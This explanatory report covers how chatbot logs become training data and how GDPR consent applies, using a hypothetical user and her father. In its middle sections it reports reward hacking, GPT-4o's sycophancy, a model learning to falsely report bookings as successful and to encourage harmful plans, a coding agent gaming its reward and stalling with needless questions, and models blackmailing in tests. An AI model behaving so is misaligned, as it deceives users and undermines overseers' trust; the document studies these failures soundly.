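# Consent and governance for training AI models on user interaction logs

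## How use of a chat product becomes training data

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text after training on large amounts of it. Much of that text comes from the web, but the companies that run chatbots also have interaction logs, which are stored records of users' sessions, including messages, replies, files, clicks, edits, ratings and technical data. Developers use these logs to train later models to behave as users want. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policy documents from six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's written policies were so vague on this point that the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chat window.

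Whether a company may train models on its users' chats depends on where the user lives and what the user has agreed to. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. The United States has state privacy laws but no general federal one, so more depends on consumer protection law and the terms that companies write. These rules apply to particular uses of particular data, so this section first describes how chats become training data.

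### One conversation

Ruth, a hypothetical user in Cork, has a free account with a chatbot. She types that her father Denis, who is 74, has had a shaking right hand since April and now loses his way mid-sentence. She attaches a photograph of his prescription and asks what could be wrong. The chatbot lists some possibilities, including Parkinson's disease.

A user asks a chatbot for a letter to Denis's doctor and edits the draft in the pane beside the chat. She deletes a sentence guessing at the diagnosis, changes "at your earliest convenience" to "this week", and copies the result. Next she asks how to raise the subject with Denis, who avoids doctors. The reply is a blunt list of arguments, so she presses the button to generate another, gets a gentler one and continues from there. Finally she asks whether he should still be driving. The chatbot only tells her to consult a professional. She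 presses thumbs-down and closes the tab.

| What Ruth does | What the company can log | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the symptoms, attaches the prescription | Her words, the photograph, the reply, the time, her device, IP address and rough location | None yet |
| Edits and copies the letter | The draft, the corrected text, the click on "copy" | Implicit |
| Regenerates the advice | Both replies, the click, the reply she continued from | Implicit |
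| Presses thumbs-down | The rating, the reply it applies to, the conversation around it | Explicit |
| Leaves | When she stopped, and whether she comes back the next day | Implicit |

Companies' disclosures are less specific than the middle column. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* covers "the features you use and the actions you take", as well as the moment when a user submits feedback on a reply. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a category called "interaction logs". Neither document lists edits or regenerations, but both phrases are broad enough to include them. Some behaviour is never logged. If Ruth had pasted the draft into a word processor and corrected it there, the company would have a record of her clicking "copy" but not of her edits.

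Her thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a judgement that a user gives on purpose. The edit, the regeneration and the departure are implicit feedback, behaviour that somebody later interprets as a judgement. Sources classify some signals differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emojis that people attach to replies, and calls those hearts implicit. But a person who adds a heart is judging the reply on purpose, so the heart is explicit feedback, like the thumbs-down.

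Developers want implicit feedback because explicit feedback is scarce. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) look instead at what users type next, because asking for more ratings can disrupt the conversation. If Ruth had answered the list of possible illnesses with "no, only his right hand", her message would have been feedback on that list.

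An edit gives a developer more information than a click does. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that one corrected text can train a model in three ways. If a user edits a letter the model drafted, the developer can train the model to imitate the final version, or can pair that version with the draft and record that the user preferred the edited one. The developer can also count the changes and train the model to reduce that number. Changing "at your earliest convenience" to "this week" counts as four changes, with two words replaced and two deleted, although Misra and colleagues count fragments of words. They assume that edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in solving their own problems, but they allow for users who stop once a text is good enough. A half-improved letter is a poor example to imitate, but the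 pair is still useful because it records only that the letter is better than the draft.

### From a pair of replies to a score

When Ruth regenerated the reply, the log recorded two replies to the same question, the blunt one she passed over and the gentle one she kept. She may have pressed the button out of curiosity, but the log doesn't record her reason. Some products show two replies side by side and ask the user to choose, which produces the same kind of pair through explicit feedback.

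Such pairs train a reward model: a language model rebuilt to output a single number, a score, in place of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two replies to one prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a reply's score of 2 is only good or bad relative to another reply's score.

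Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. When the user preferred a, the loss is

−log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

with the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model starts by scoring the gentle reply 0.5 and the blunt one 1.3. The difference is −0.8, and σ(−0.8) is 0.31, so the model puts the chance of Ruth's actual choice at 31%. The loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, in whatever direction reduces the loss. Here that means raising the gentle reply's score relative to the blunt one's. If the scores move to 1.1 and 0.7, the probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51.

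The strength of the push on the difference between the scores is 1 − σ(r(a) − r(b)). It is 0.69 at the start of the example, 0.40 after the change, and below 0.05 for a pair that the model already scores three points apart in the right order. Pairs that contradict the current scores therefore change them most. In practice, a single pair would move the scores far less than in this example. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, whose methods it reused for ChatGPT, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

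The thumbs-down does not fit the formula, because the reply about driving is not paired with another reply. Han and colleagues dealt with the same problem by training a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. If p is the predicted probability, the loss is −log p for a reply that got one and −log(1 − p) for a reply that did not. A developer can treat thumbs-down the same way. If a model gave Ruth's thumbs-down a probability of 0.2, its loss would be −log 0.2, or 1.61.

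Each of Meta's million training examples contained the rated reply, the prompt before it and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. An example built from Ruth's complaint about the driving advice would therefore include Denis's symptoms, which she described only a few turns earlier. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as it stood in December 2025, the company likewise stores the whole conversation with a rating and may train on it.

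### From the score to the chat model

At this point nothing has changed in the chatbot itself. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the chat model generates replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The alignment objective, the measure of good behaviour that training pushes the model to maximise, is usually the average over many replies of

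r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here x is the prompt and y is the reply. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training produces that reply, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the copy, and β sets its size. If training has made a reply ten times as probable, the logarithm is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, which reduces a score of 1.1 to 0.87. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce replies that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

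Han and colleagues took the prompts for the part of training that used the heart score from real traffic. Ruth's question about driving could therefore enter at this stage even if she had never rated, edited or regenerated anything. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the chat model directly on preference pairs. Misra and colleagues apply this method to edited texts.

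### Other uses of the same log

In fine-tuning on the text itself, the developer picks a reply worth copying and trains the chat model to imitate it by giving a high probability to each successive piece. The chatbot need not have written the reply. Google's human reviewers read a subset of chats and suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models. If a developer used Ruth's corrected letter in this way, the model would learn to produce its words, including Denis's name and the mention of his tremor. With a reward model, the letter can help set the scores, but the chat model trains on its own replies. This difference matters for memorisation, which occurs when a model stores training text in a form that someone can later extract.

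Safety classifiers are separate models that sort messages or replies into acceptable and unacceptable. If Ruth had asked how many of her father's tablets would be dangerous, an automatic check might have flagged the conversation. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, and it treats this use separately from the user's choice to let chats improve Claude. Google lists updating safety classifiers as one of its purposes for processing Gemini data.

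Memory features involve no training. The software stores notes from past chats ("father Denis, tremor in right hand") and adds them to the model's input when Ruth returns. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged and affects only her account. The notes can still be sensitive, and Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers.

The same chat log can supply data for a reward model, a fine-tuning set, a safety classifier and a memory file, and a setting that stops one of these uses may not stop the others. For example, if a Gemini user turns off the setting that permits training, Google may still use their chats for safety and security.

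### The legal vocabulary

European law sets separate conditions for each purpose for which a company uses personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about a living person who can be identified, directly or by combining sources. Ruth's email address, IP address and messages all qualify. A company must meet an extra condition to use special category data, which is personal data on health, beliefs, sexuality and similar matters. People tend to disclose more of this data in conversation than on a form. King and colleagues observe that people who discuss an illness with a chatbot often also reveal the circumstances, such as how they got it.

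The controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data. For someone in Ireland using ChatGPT, that is OpenAI Ireland Limited. A processor, such as a hosting firm, handles the data only on a controller's instructions. The same company can be a controller for some data and a processor for other data. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, so different terms would have applied if Ruth had typed her question into her employer's ChatGPT account.

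A controller needs at least one of six legal bases for each use:

- Consent: the person has agreed to this particular use.
- Contract: the controller needs the data to deliver what the person signed up for, such as an answer to Ruth's question.
- Legal obligation: a law requires the use, as with billing records.
- Vital interests: the use protects somebody's life or physical safety.
- Public task: the controller needs the data for an official function or a task in the public interest.
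- Legitimate interest: the controller or a third party has a lawful interest in the use, the use is necessary for it, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

OpenAI cites all of these legal bases except public task somewhere in its European policy. Both OpenAI and Google rely on legitimate interest, not consent, to train on chats. For memory, which is much the same feature at both companies, Google asks for consent, while OpenAI bases personalisation mainly on contract and legitimate interest.

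Chats can also contain personal data about people who do not have accounts. Most of what Ruth typed is health data about her father, Denis. He has no account, has seen no privacy notice and has no setting to change. He has not agreed to anything, and Ruth cannot consent for him merely because she is his daughter. Google acknowledges that users supply personal data about other people, and it relies on legitimate interest when it processes such data to answer a request. It also tells users to upload only content that they have the rights and permissions to use, which in practice leaves it to Ruth to ask her father before she photographs his prescription. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before contractors review it, but this does not remove Denis's name, age and symptoms from what Ruth wrote.

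## What user feedback teaches a model, and where it misleads

Programming tools provide some of the clearest evidence that a model can learn from its users, because a programmer who sees a suggested edit either accepts it or doesn't. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained Tab on these reactions in 2025. In their simplified version, a suggestion earns the model 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

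0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%. The method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, and each update changes what the model suggests. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects the next batch of reactions within about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. That works out to almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

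Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a retrained version every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Conversations seldom produce such a clear signal. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried a request again and added some feedback. Just over 1% were praise. Most of what a developer can learn from a chat therefore comes from complaints and corrections.

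Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on such messages without a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. The researchers show the model the objection together with the original question and recalculate how probable each word of its first reply would have been. The training signal for each word is

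log( probability with the objection / probability without it ).

If the user's objection cuts the probability of the first superfluous word from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely next time. Training this way on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where another model judges the replies. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. A smaller model gained eight points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding prompts.

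### How much the feedback itself contributes

A model can improve after training on user logs without learning much from the users' reactions. The logs also contain realistic requests, and a good model can write better answers to them without any feedback on the old ones.

Jin and colleagues tested for this by having a model rewrite replies that users had complained about, then training it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. An AI judge preferred the model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards. A control model, trained on rewrites produced without using the complaints, reached 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain came without the feedback. Using a reward model to remove poor rewrites also increased the method's gain on standard benchmarks from 3.3 points to 17.7.

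Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result. They used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers to WildChat prompts and trained smaller models to imitate them. On WildBench, a benchmark of long and complex requests, Mistral-7B scored 56.2 after training on fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts, but 31.8 after training on answers that took account of users' complaints. Using the complaints improved scores on MT-Bench, an easier benchmark. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow exact instructions less closely.

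Praise was also a poor guide, because users tended to praise the model when it complied with inappropriate requests. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it as encouragement. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would therefore reward some replies that broke those rules.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the way researchers measure the benefit of user feedback is flawed. They took 1,000 real complaints and asked models to revise the original replies, both with and without seeing the complaint. A large model resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision informed by the complaint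 had fixed the problem, an AI judge shown both revisions chose the corrected one only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. If AI judges miss these corrections, studies that rely on them will understate the value of feedback.

That is a serious objection to Liu and colleagues, who used a reward model and GPT-4 as judges. But the resolution rates also have a weakness. For real conversations, a complaint counted as "resolved" if a judge model rated the revision as addressing it, and a model that has read the complaint has an obvious advantage. Human annotators' agreement with that judge was also low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment didn't train any model, so it shows only that a complaint helps to repair the reply it concerns, not that it improves replies to other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only 48% of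 the complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A user who requests a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has expressed a personal preference, and a model that learned from it would give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

### Approval at the moment of rating

Explicit feedback doesn't require deciding whether a message is a complaint, but it has a different fault. Han and colleagues combined the score from Meta's heart model with helpfulness and safety scores from reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements. They then released three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and ran each on at least a million prompts.

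| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase raised the rate from 1 heart per thousand messages to about 1.28. Both the increase and the fall in helpfulness were real. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained hardest on hearts began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

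A rating records whether someone approves of a reply when they read it, but whether the reply serves them can depend on things they can't see or on what happens later. Ruth gave a thumbs-down to the advice to ask a professional whether her father, Denis, should still drive. She might well have preferred a confident yes, and if that answer was wrong, she might have found out only after an accident. Denis's safety is at stake, but he doesn't rate the replies.

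A modest weight on approval can change which reply training favours. Suppose a cautious reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a reassuring one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, their totals are 0.8 + 0.5w and 0.6 + 0.9w. Training favours the cautious reply when w is below 0.5 and the reassuring one when w is above 0.5.

OpenAI appears to have run into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that developers call sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together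 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the incident cannot show how much the ratings alone contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. A trial with a small group of users went well, but it measured success partly by thumbs ratings, which flattery tends to improve. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

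Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced worse behaviour in the laboratory (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told of it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use. When only 2% of them rewarded such support, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

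Ordinary safeguards worked only in part. Adding standard safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then began discouraging users from booking at all. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because most of their behaviour had not changed. The experiments show that a small minority of users rewarding such conduct would be enough for a model to learn it, but they do not measure how often real people would reward it, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' dispositions themselves.

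Cursor's experience is more encouraging, though its model, Composer, gamed the reward too. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command. The model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it put off risky edits by asking needless questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and corrected the reward. They argue that real users make gaming harder to sustain, because people with work to finish don't put up with it. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly when it is wrong, but less convincing for advice about a parent's health, where a bad answer can please the user for months.

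### Substitutes for user logs

The oldest alternative is to pay people to compare replies. Paid raters follow written guidelines and have no personal stake in hearing that a plan is good. Williams and colleagues add that the model usually has no information about the rater, so it cannot tailor its manipulation to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Han and colleagues object that paid raters' judgements may not match everyday users' priorities, which is why they turned to hearts. Meta still kept the paid raters' scores in training to limit the damage hearts could do.

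AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model. It is cheap enough to use on millions of replies, and it often works well. When Jin and colleagues trained a model using a general-purpose reward model that had no information about individual users, the trained model's AlpacaEval score rose from 20.9 to 77.0. Giving the reward model a summary of each user's tastes raised the score only to 77.9. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that an AI judge tends to miss the same errors as the model it is judging.

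Developers can check the results of some tasks without asking anyone's opinion. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, a later version of its agent, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model must rebuild it, and the program's tests determine the reward. The model found ways to game these tasks too, but they use no record of what customers typed.

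Developers can also simulate the user. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems and generated messages that pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. Training on these exchanges raised a model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. *UserRL* (2025), a framework of eight environments for training on simulated users, produced models whose skills carried over to other simulated users and, in certain evaluations, to real people. But Jackson and colleagues find that a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer. Simulation also does not solve the problem of approval, since the chatbot that lied about bookings learned to lie from simulated users.

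Training on written principles relies least on user data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports work on Anthropic's models, some of which had behaved badly in fictional tests that gave them a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining similar opportunities cut its rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to 3%.

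The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Claude wrote the scenarios and replies, then revised the replies against its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. This set of 3 million tokens, or word fragments, worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. Without the revision, the misconduct rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

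None of this required records of customers' conversations with Claude. But the tests concerned serious misconduct, so they provide little evidence about whether a letter to a doctor has the right tone. Claude's training also included conventional human feedback on chats, so the experiments do not show that written principles could replace that feedback.

### Which lessons need users' logs

A European company that trains on chats under legitimate interest must show that the processing is necessary. The experiments suggest that whether it is necessary depends on what the model is meant to learn.

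The case for live data is strongest for behaviour that occurs only in use. No rater can tell Cursor whether a programmer in the middle of a task wants to see a suggestion, and records of reactions to an older model are a poor guide to the new one. Live use can also supply the volume needed when feedback is rare or noisy. Meta's training set contained 100,000 replies with hearts, which would take about 100 million messages to collect at one heart per thousand messages. Composer's training uses billions of tokens from user interactions in each round because the signal is so noisy.

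Information about a user's tastes also has to come from that user, but personalising responses may not require further training on their chats. When Jin and colleagues gave their trained model a summary of a user's earlier conversations, its personalisation score rose from 54.6 to 62.5 with no change to its parameters. A memory feature could supply such a summary.

Real requests let a model practise on what people actually ask, and a company can collect them without using everyone's chats by default. People in WildChat shared their logs in exchange for free access to a chatbot, and Jin and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues both report gains from that collection. With the same amount of data, a model learned more from the conversations of 1,268 users than from those of ten. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and Misra and colleagues allow for a similar mismatch between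 the people in a log and the people a model later serves.

The case for training on user feedback is weakest for testable correctness, refusing dangerous requests and honesty under pressure. Developers have other ways to teach these, and training for user approval can make a model worse at them. Meta's heart model sometimes gave proper refusals low scores and was poor at telling true statements from false ones.

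Live use also reveals faults that companies did not think to test for. OpenAI recognised the extent of GPT-4o's flattery within two days of releasing it, partly from users' feedback. But a company can find faults by reading feedback without training a model on it. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it planned to let users opt in to testing some models before release.

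## Consent as data protection law defines it

A user who volunteers to test an unreleased model actively agrees to something, but most people whose chats train a model do not. OpenAI and Google rely on legitimate interest rather than claiming that these people consented. Consent still matters in Europe because companies often need it to use health data and to read information from a user's device.

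The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject is the person the data describes. That person must express the wish through a statement or a clear action. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), is the most detailed official explanation. The EDPB brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Those regulators give weight to its guidelines, but courts make the final decision on what the law means.

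Article 7 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires the company to prove that it obtained consent. The European Data Protection Board suggests keeping a record of the session in which the person agreed and a copy of what they saw on screen.

### A switch already set to on

The leading case on default settings concerns Planet49, a German company that put two boxes on the entry page of its online prize draw. Players had to tick the first, which allowed other companies to send them marketing, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2019). The second was already ticked and allowed cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, for advertising.

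A German consumer federation sued, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's press summary of the judgment, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019), explains that leaving the second box ticked was not valid consent because users had to untick it to refuse. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to cookies either.

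Someone who leaves a pre-ticked box alone may agree with it or may never have read it. The same is true of a training setting that is on by default, so a user who never changes it has not consented. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) likewise rejects any design that requires people to act to avoid agreeing. Default-on training can still be lawful, but the company needs a legal basis other than consent.

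### A pop-up that blocks the chat

Suppose Ruth opens the chatbot and sees a message asking whether the company may train on her chats. She can't continue until she answers. Anthropic gave its users this kind of choice in 2025.

Consent is free only if the person can refuse without detriment. A chatbot may require users to answer a consent request, but not to agree to it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that a request may need to interrupt what someone is doing. A user's "yes" can be valid if "yes" and "no" are equally easy to choose and the chatbot works equally well after either. It is not valid if the only way past the message is a button marked "accept". A single click also cannot both accept new terms of service and give consent to training.

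Consent is harder to judge when the user loses something by refusing. The EDPB describes an app that asks for access to a phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and works only partly after the user withdraws permission. That consent was never valid, and the company must delete the data. But a shop may send personalised discounts to customers who share their preferences and general ones to everybody else, because those who refuse lose only an extra. By that reasoning, a chatbot company could probably offer a small bonus for agreeing, but it would be much harder to defend taking saved chats away from people who refuse.

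A company might also train on chats in the free version of its chatbot and promise not to in the paid version. The EDPB accepts a choice between two versions if the same company offers both and they are genuinely equivalent. It also warns that consent to marketing may not be freely given if a bank raises its fees for customers who refuse. A monthly charge for keeping chats out of training is open to the same objection. The company can't reply that users could switch to a rival's chatbot, because the EDPB does not count alternatives from other providers.

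Freely given consent is even rarer at work. If Ruth's employer asked its staff to let a developer train on their chats, many would worry about the consequences of refusing. The EDPB therefore thinks employees can consent freely only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing has no adverse effect at all.

### A thumbs-down meant as a complaint

If a user presses thumbs-down because advice about her father's driving was no use to her, OpenAI's policy allows the company to train on the whole conversation.

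Ruth acted deliberately, unlike the lottery player who left a box ticked. But she was complaining about a reply, and an action counts as consent only if people can distinguish it from ordinary use of the service. The EDPB accepts actions as varied as swiping a bar or turning a phone in a figure of eight, provided the screen makes clear what the user is agreeing to. A thumbs-down could therefore express consent if a notice beside the button explained that pressing it allowed training on the conversation.

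That notice would also have to meet the requirement that consent be informed. At a minimum, people need to know who the controller is, which data it will use and what for, and that they can withdraw consent. The company must also tell them about any risky transfers abroad and certain kinds of automated decisions. It can't leave these facts in its general terms. Ruth most needs to know how much she is handing over. She rated one reply about driving, but the conversation also contains Denis's symptoms and a photograph of his prescription. She won't learn that from a help page she has never opened. The EDPB suggests that companies test their wording on a panel of customers and revise it until the customers understand it.

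Even with a good notice, Ruth could not complain without also agreeing to training. A better design would record her complaint first and then ask separately whether the company may train on the conversation. If she didn't answer, the company would treat that as a refusal.

### One permission for training, safety and advertising

Consent must also be specific, so each purpose needs separate consent. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that asks customers, in a single request, to accept marketing emails and to let it share their details with other companies in its group. The consent is invalid because customers can't accept one and refuse the other. A chatbot provider that asked for a single permission covering training, safety and advertising would have the same problem.

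The company may not need consent for all three. If it intends to check chats for safety whether or not the user agrees, it should explain that and leave safety checks out of the consent request. The EDPB considers it fundamentally unfair to ask for consent while relying on another legal basis.

Different operations can share one consent if they serve the same purpose. Training a reward model on Ruth's edits and training the chat model to imitate her corrected letter are both meant to improve replies, so one consent request could plausibly cover both, but targeted advertising would need a separate one.

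It is unclear how precisely the company must describe "better replies". The EDPB's guidelines cite "improving users' experience" as a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail, yet they treat as valid an optional box that lets a company use crash reports to improve its software. That example is mainly about the act of ticking the box. Crash reports also have a narrow range of contents and an obvious use, whereas a chat can contain almost anything and can help teach a model almost any behaviour.

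Companies often collect chats before they have chosen the alignment objective. A developer may want shorter replies at first and later want replies that bring people back more often. It can still set limits in advance on what it will use the chats for. For example, it could ask to train on chats "to make replies more accurate and easier to follow, but not to increase the time you spend here". It would then need to ask again only for objectives outside those limits. The EDPB applies this approach to a cable company that has consent to use people's viewing habits to suggest films, and must ask again before letting others use those habits to target advertising.

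Meta's experiment with heart emojis shows why the wording matters. Training for hearts made the chatbot less helpful, and someone who had agreed to training for "more helpful replies" could fairly object that they had not agreed to that. The guidelines date from 2020, before ChatGPT, and don't settle how much a training objective can change before the company must ask for consent again.

### Changing one's mind

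People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The EDPB's example is a music festival that obtains consent with one click when it sells a ticket but makes people phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw it. That breaks the rule even though the call is free. If Ruth agreed to training with one tap in an app, she should not have to send an email to withdraw consent.

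Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful. The company must stop the use that depended on consent, and must delete the data unless it holds the data for another purpose with its own legal basis. If a user withdraws consent, or the consent turns out to have been invalid, the company can't switch to claiming legitimate interest for the same use. Because users can withdraw consent at any time, companies have a practical reason not to rely on it.

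It is fairly simple to stop using stored chats and delete them. A model already trained on them is harder to deal with, because deleting Ruth's letter from a database does not remove what the model learned from it.

### Health data, children and relatives

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using special category data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which requires an express statement. A "yes" box beside the words "I consent to the processing of my data" can be enough, but one beside "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" is not, because a person who ticks it acknowledges the processing without agreeing to it. For medical records, the EDPB suggests asking the person to agree by email and then confirm with a code or link.

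A company needs explicit consent or another exception even when it can't provide the service without the data. For example, a company that makes ski goggles to a customer's prescription needs explicit consent to use that prescription. If Ruth asked a chatbot about her own migraines, the chatbot's provider would need one of these just to process her question. Training on the answer she received would be a further purpose.

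Express consent to the use of sensitive data is difficult for a chatbot company to get, because the company doesn't know what people will type. A general "yes" to training may not count as express agreement to the use of health data. The company could name health and other sensitive topics in its first request. It could also ask when such a topic comes up, but it would have to analyse the message to know when to ask.

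Article 8 of the GDPR covers children's consent to online services offered directly to them. If a child is under 16, or under a lower national limit of at least 13, a parent or guardian must give or authorise the consent. The company must make reasonable efforts to check that they have, and should seek more proof when the use is riskier. An emailed confirmation from a parent may be enough in a low-risk case. Article 8 applies only where the company relies on consent, so a company that trains on teenagers' chats under legitimate interest doesn't need a parent's permission under this article, though it must still justify the use.

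Under the GDPR, consent is a person's agreement to the use of data about themselves. The GDPR lets a parent consent for a young child, but Denis is an adult who can decide for himself, so Ruth can't consent for him. She might be able to if he had given her legal authority to act for him. Denis could consent himself if somebody told him which company wanted his data, what for, and how to withdraw his consent, but the company has no contact with him.

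Ruth's consent, even if fully valid, therefore covers only part of her conversation. To train on the rest, the company needs another legal basis for Denis's data and an Article 9 exception for his symptoms.

### Information read from a device

The ePrivacy Directive, which is older than the GDPR, separately requires a company to get consent before it stores information on a user's device or reads information already there, unless this is essential to the service. HSF Kramer (2019), a law firm, notes that the consent must meet the GDPR's standard. In Planet49, the CJEU held that the rule applies even if the information is not personal data, so a company can't avoid it by removing names. A company also can't rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent.

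The rule clearly covers a cookie that recognises Ruth when she returns. It applies less clearly to her messages, because she sends those herself. Implicit feedback is harder to classify. A script in the web page may report that she clicked "copy" or deleted a sentence, and lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as reading information stored on her device. If it does, and the report is not essential to the service, the company needs consent to collect it, whatever its legal basis for training.

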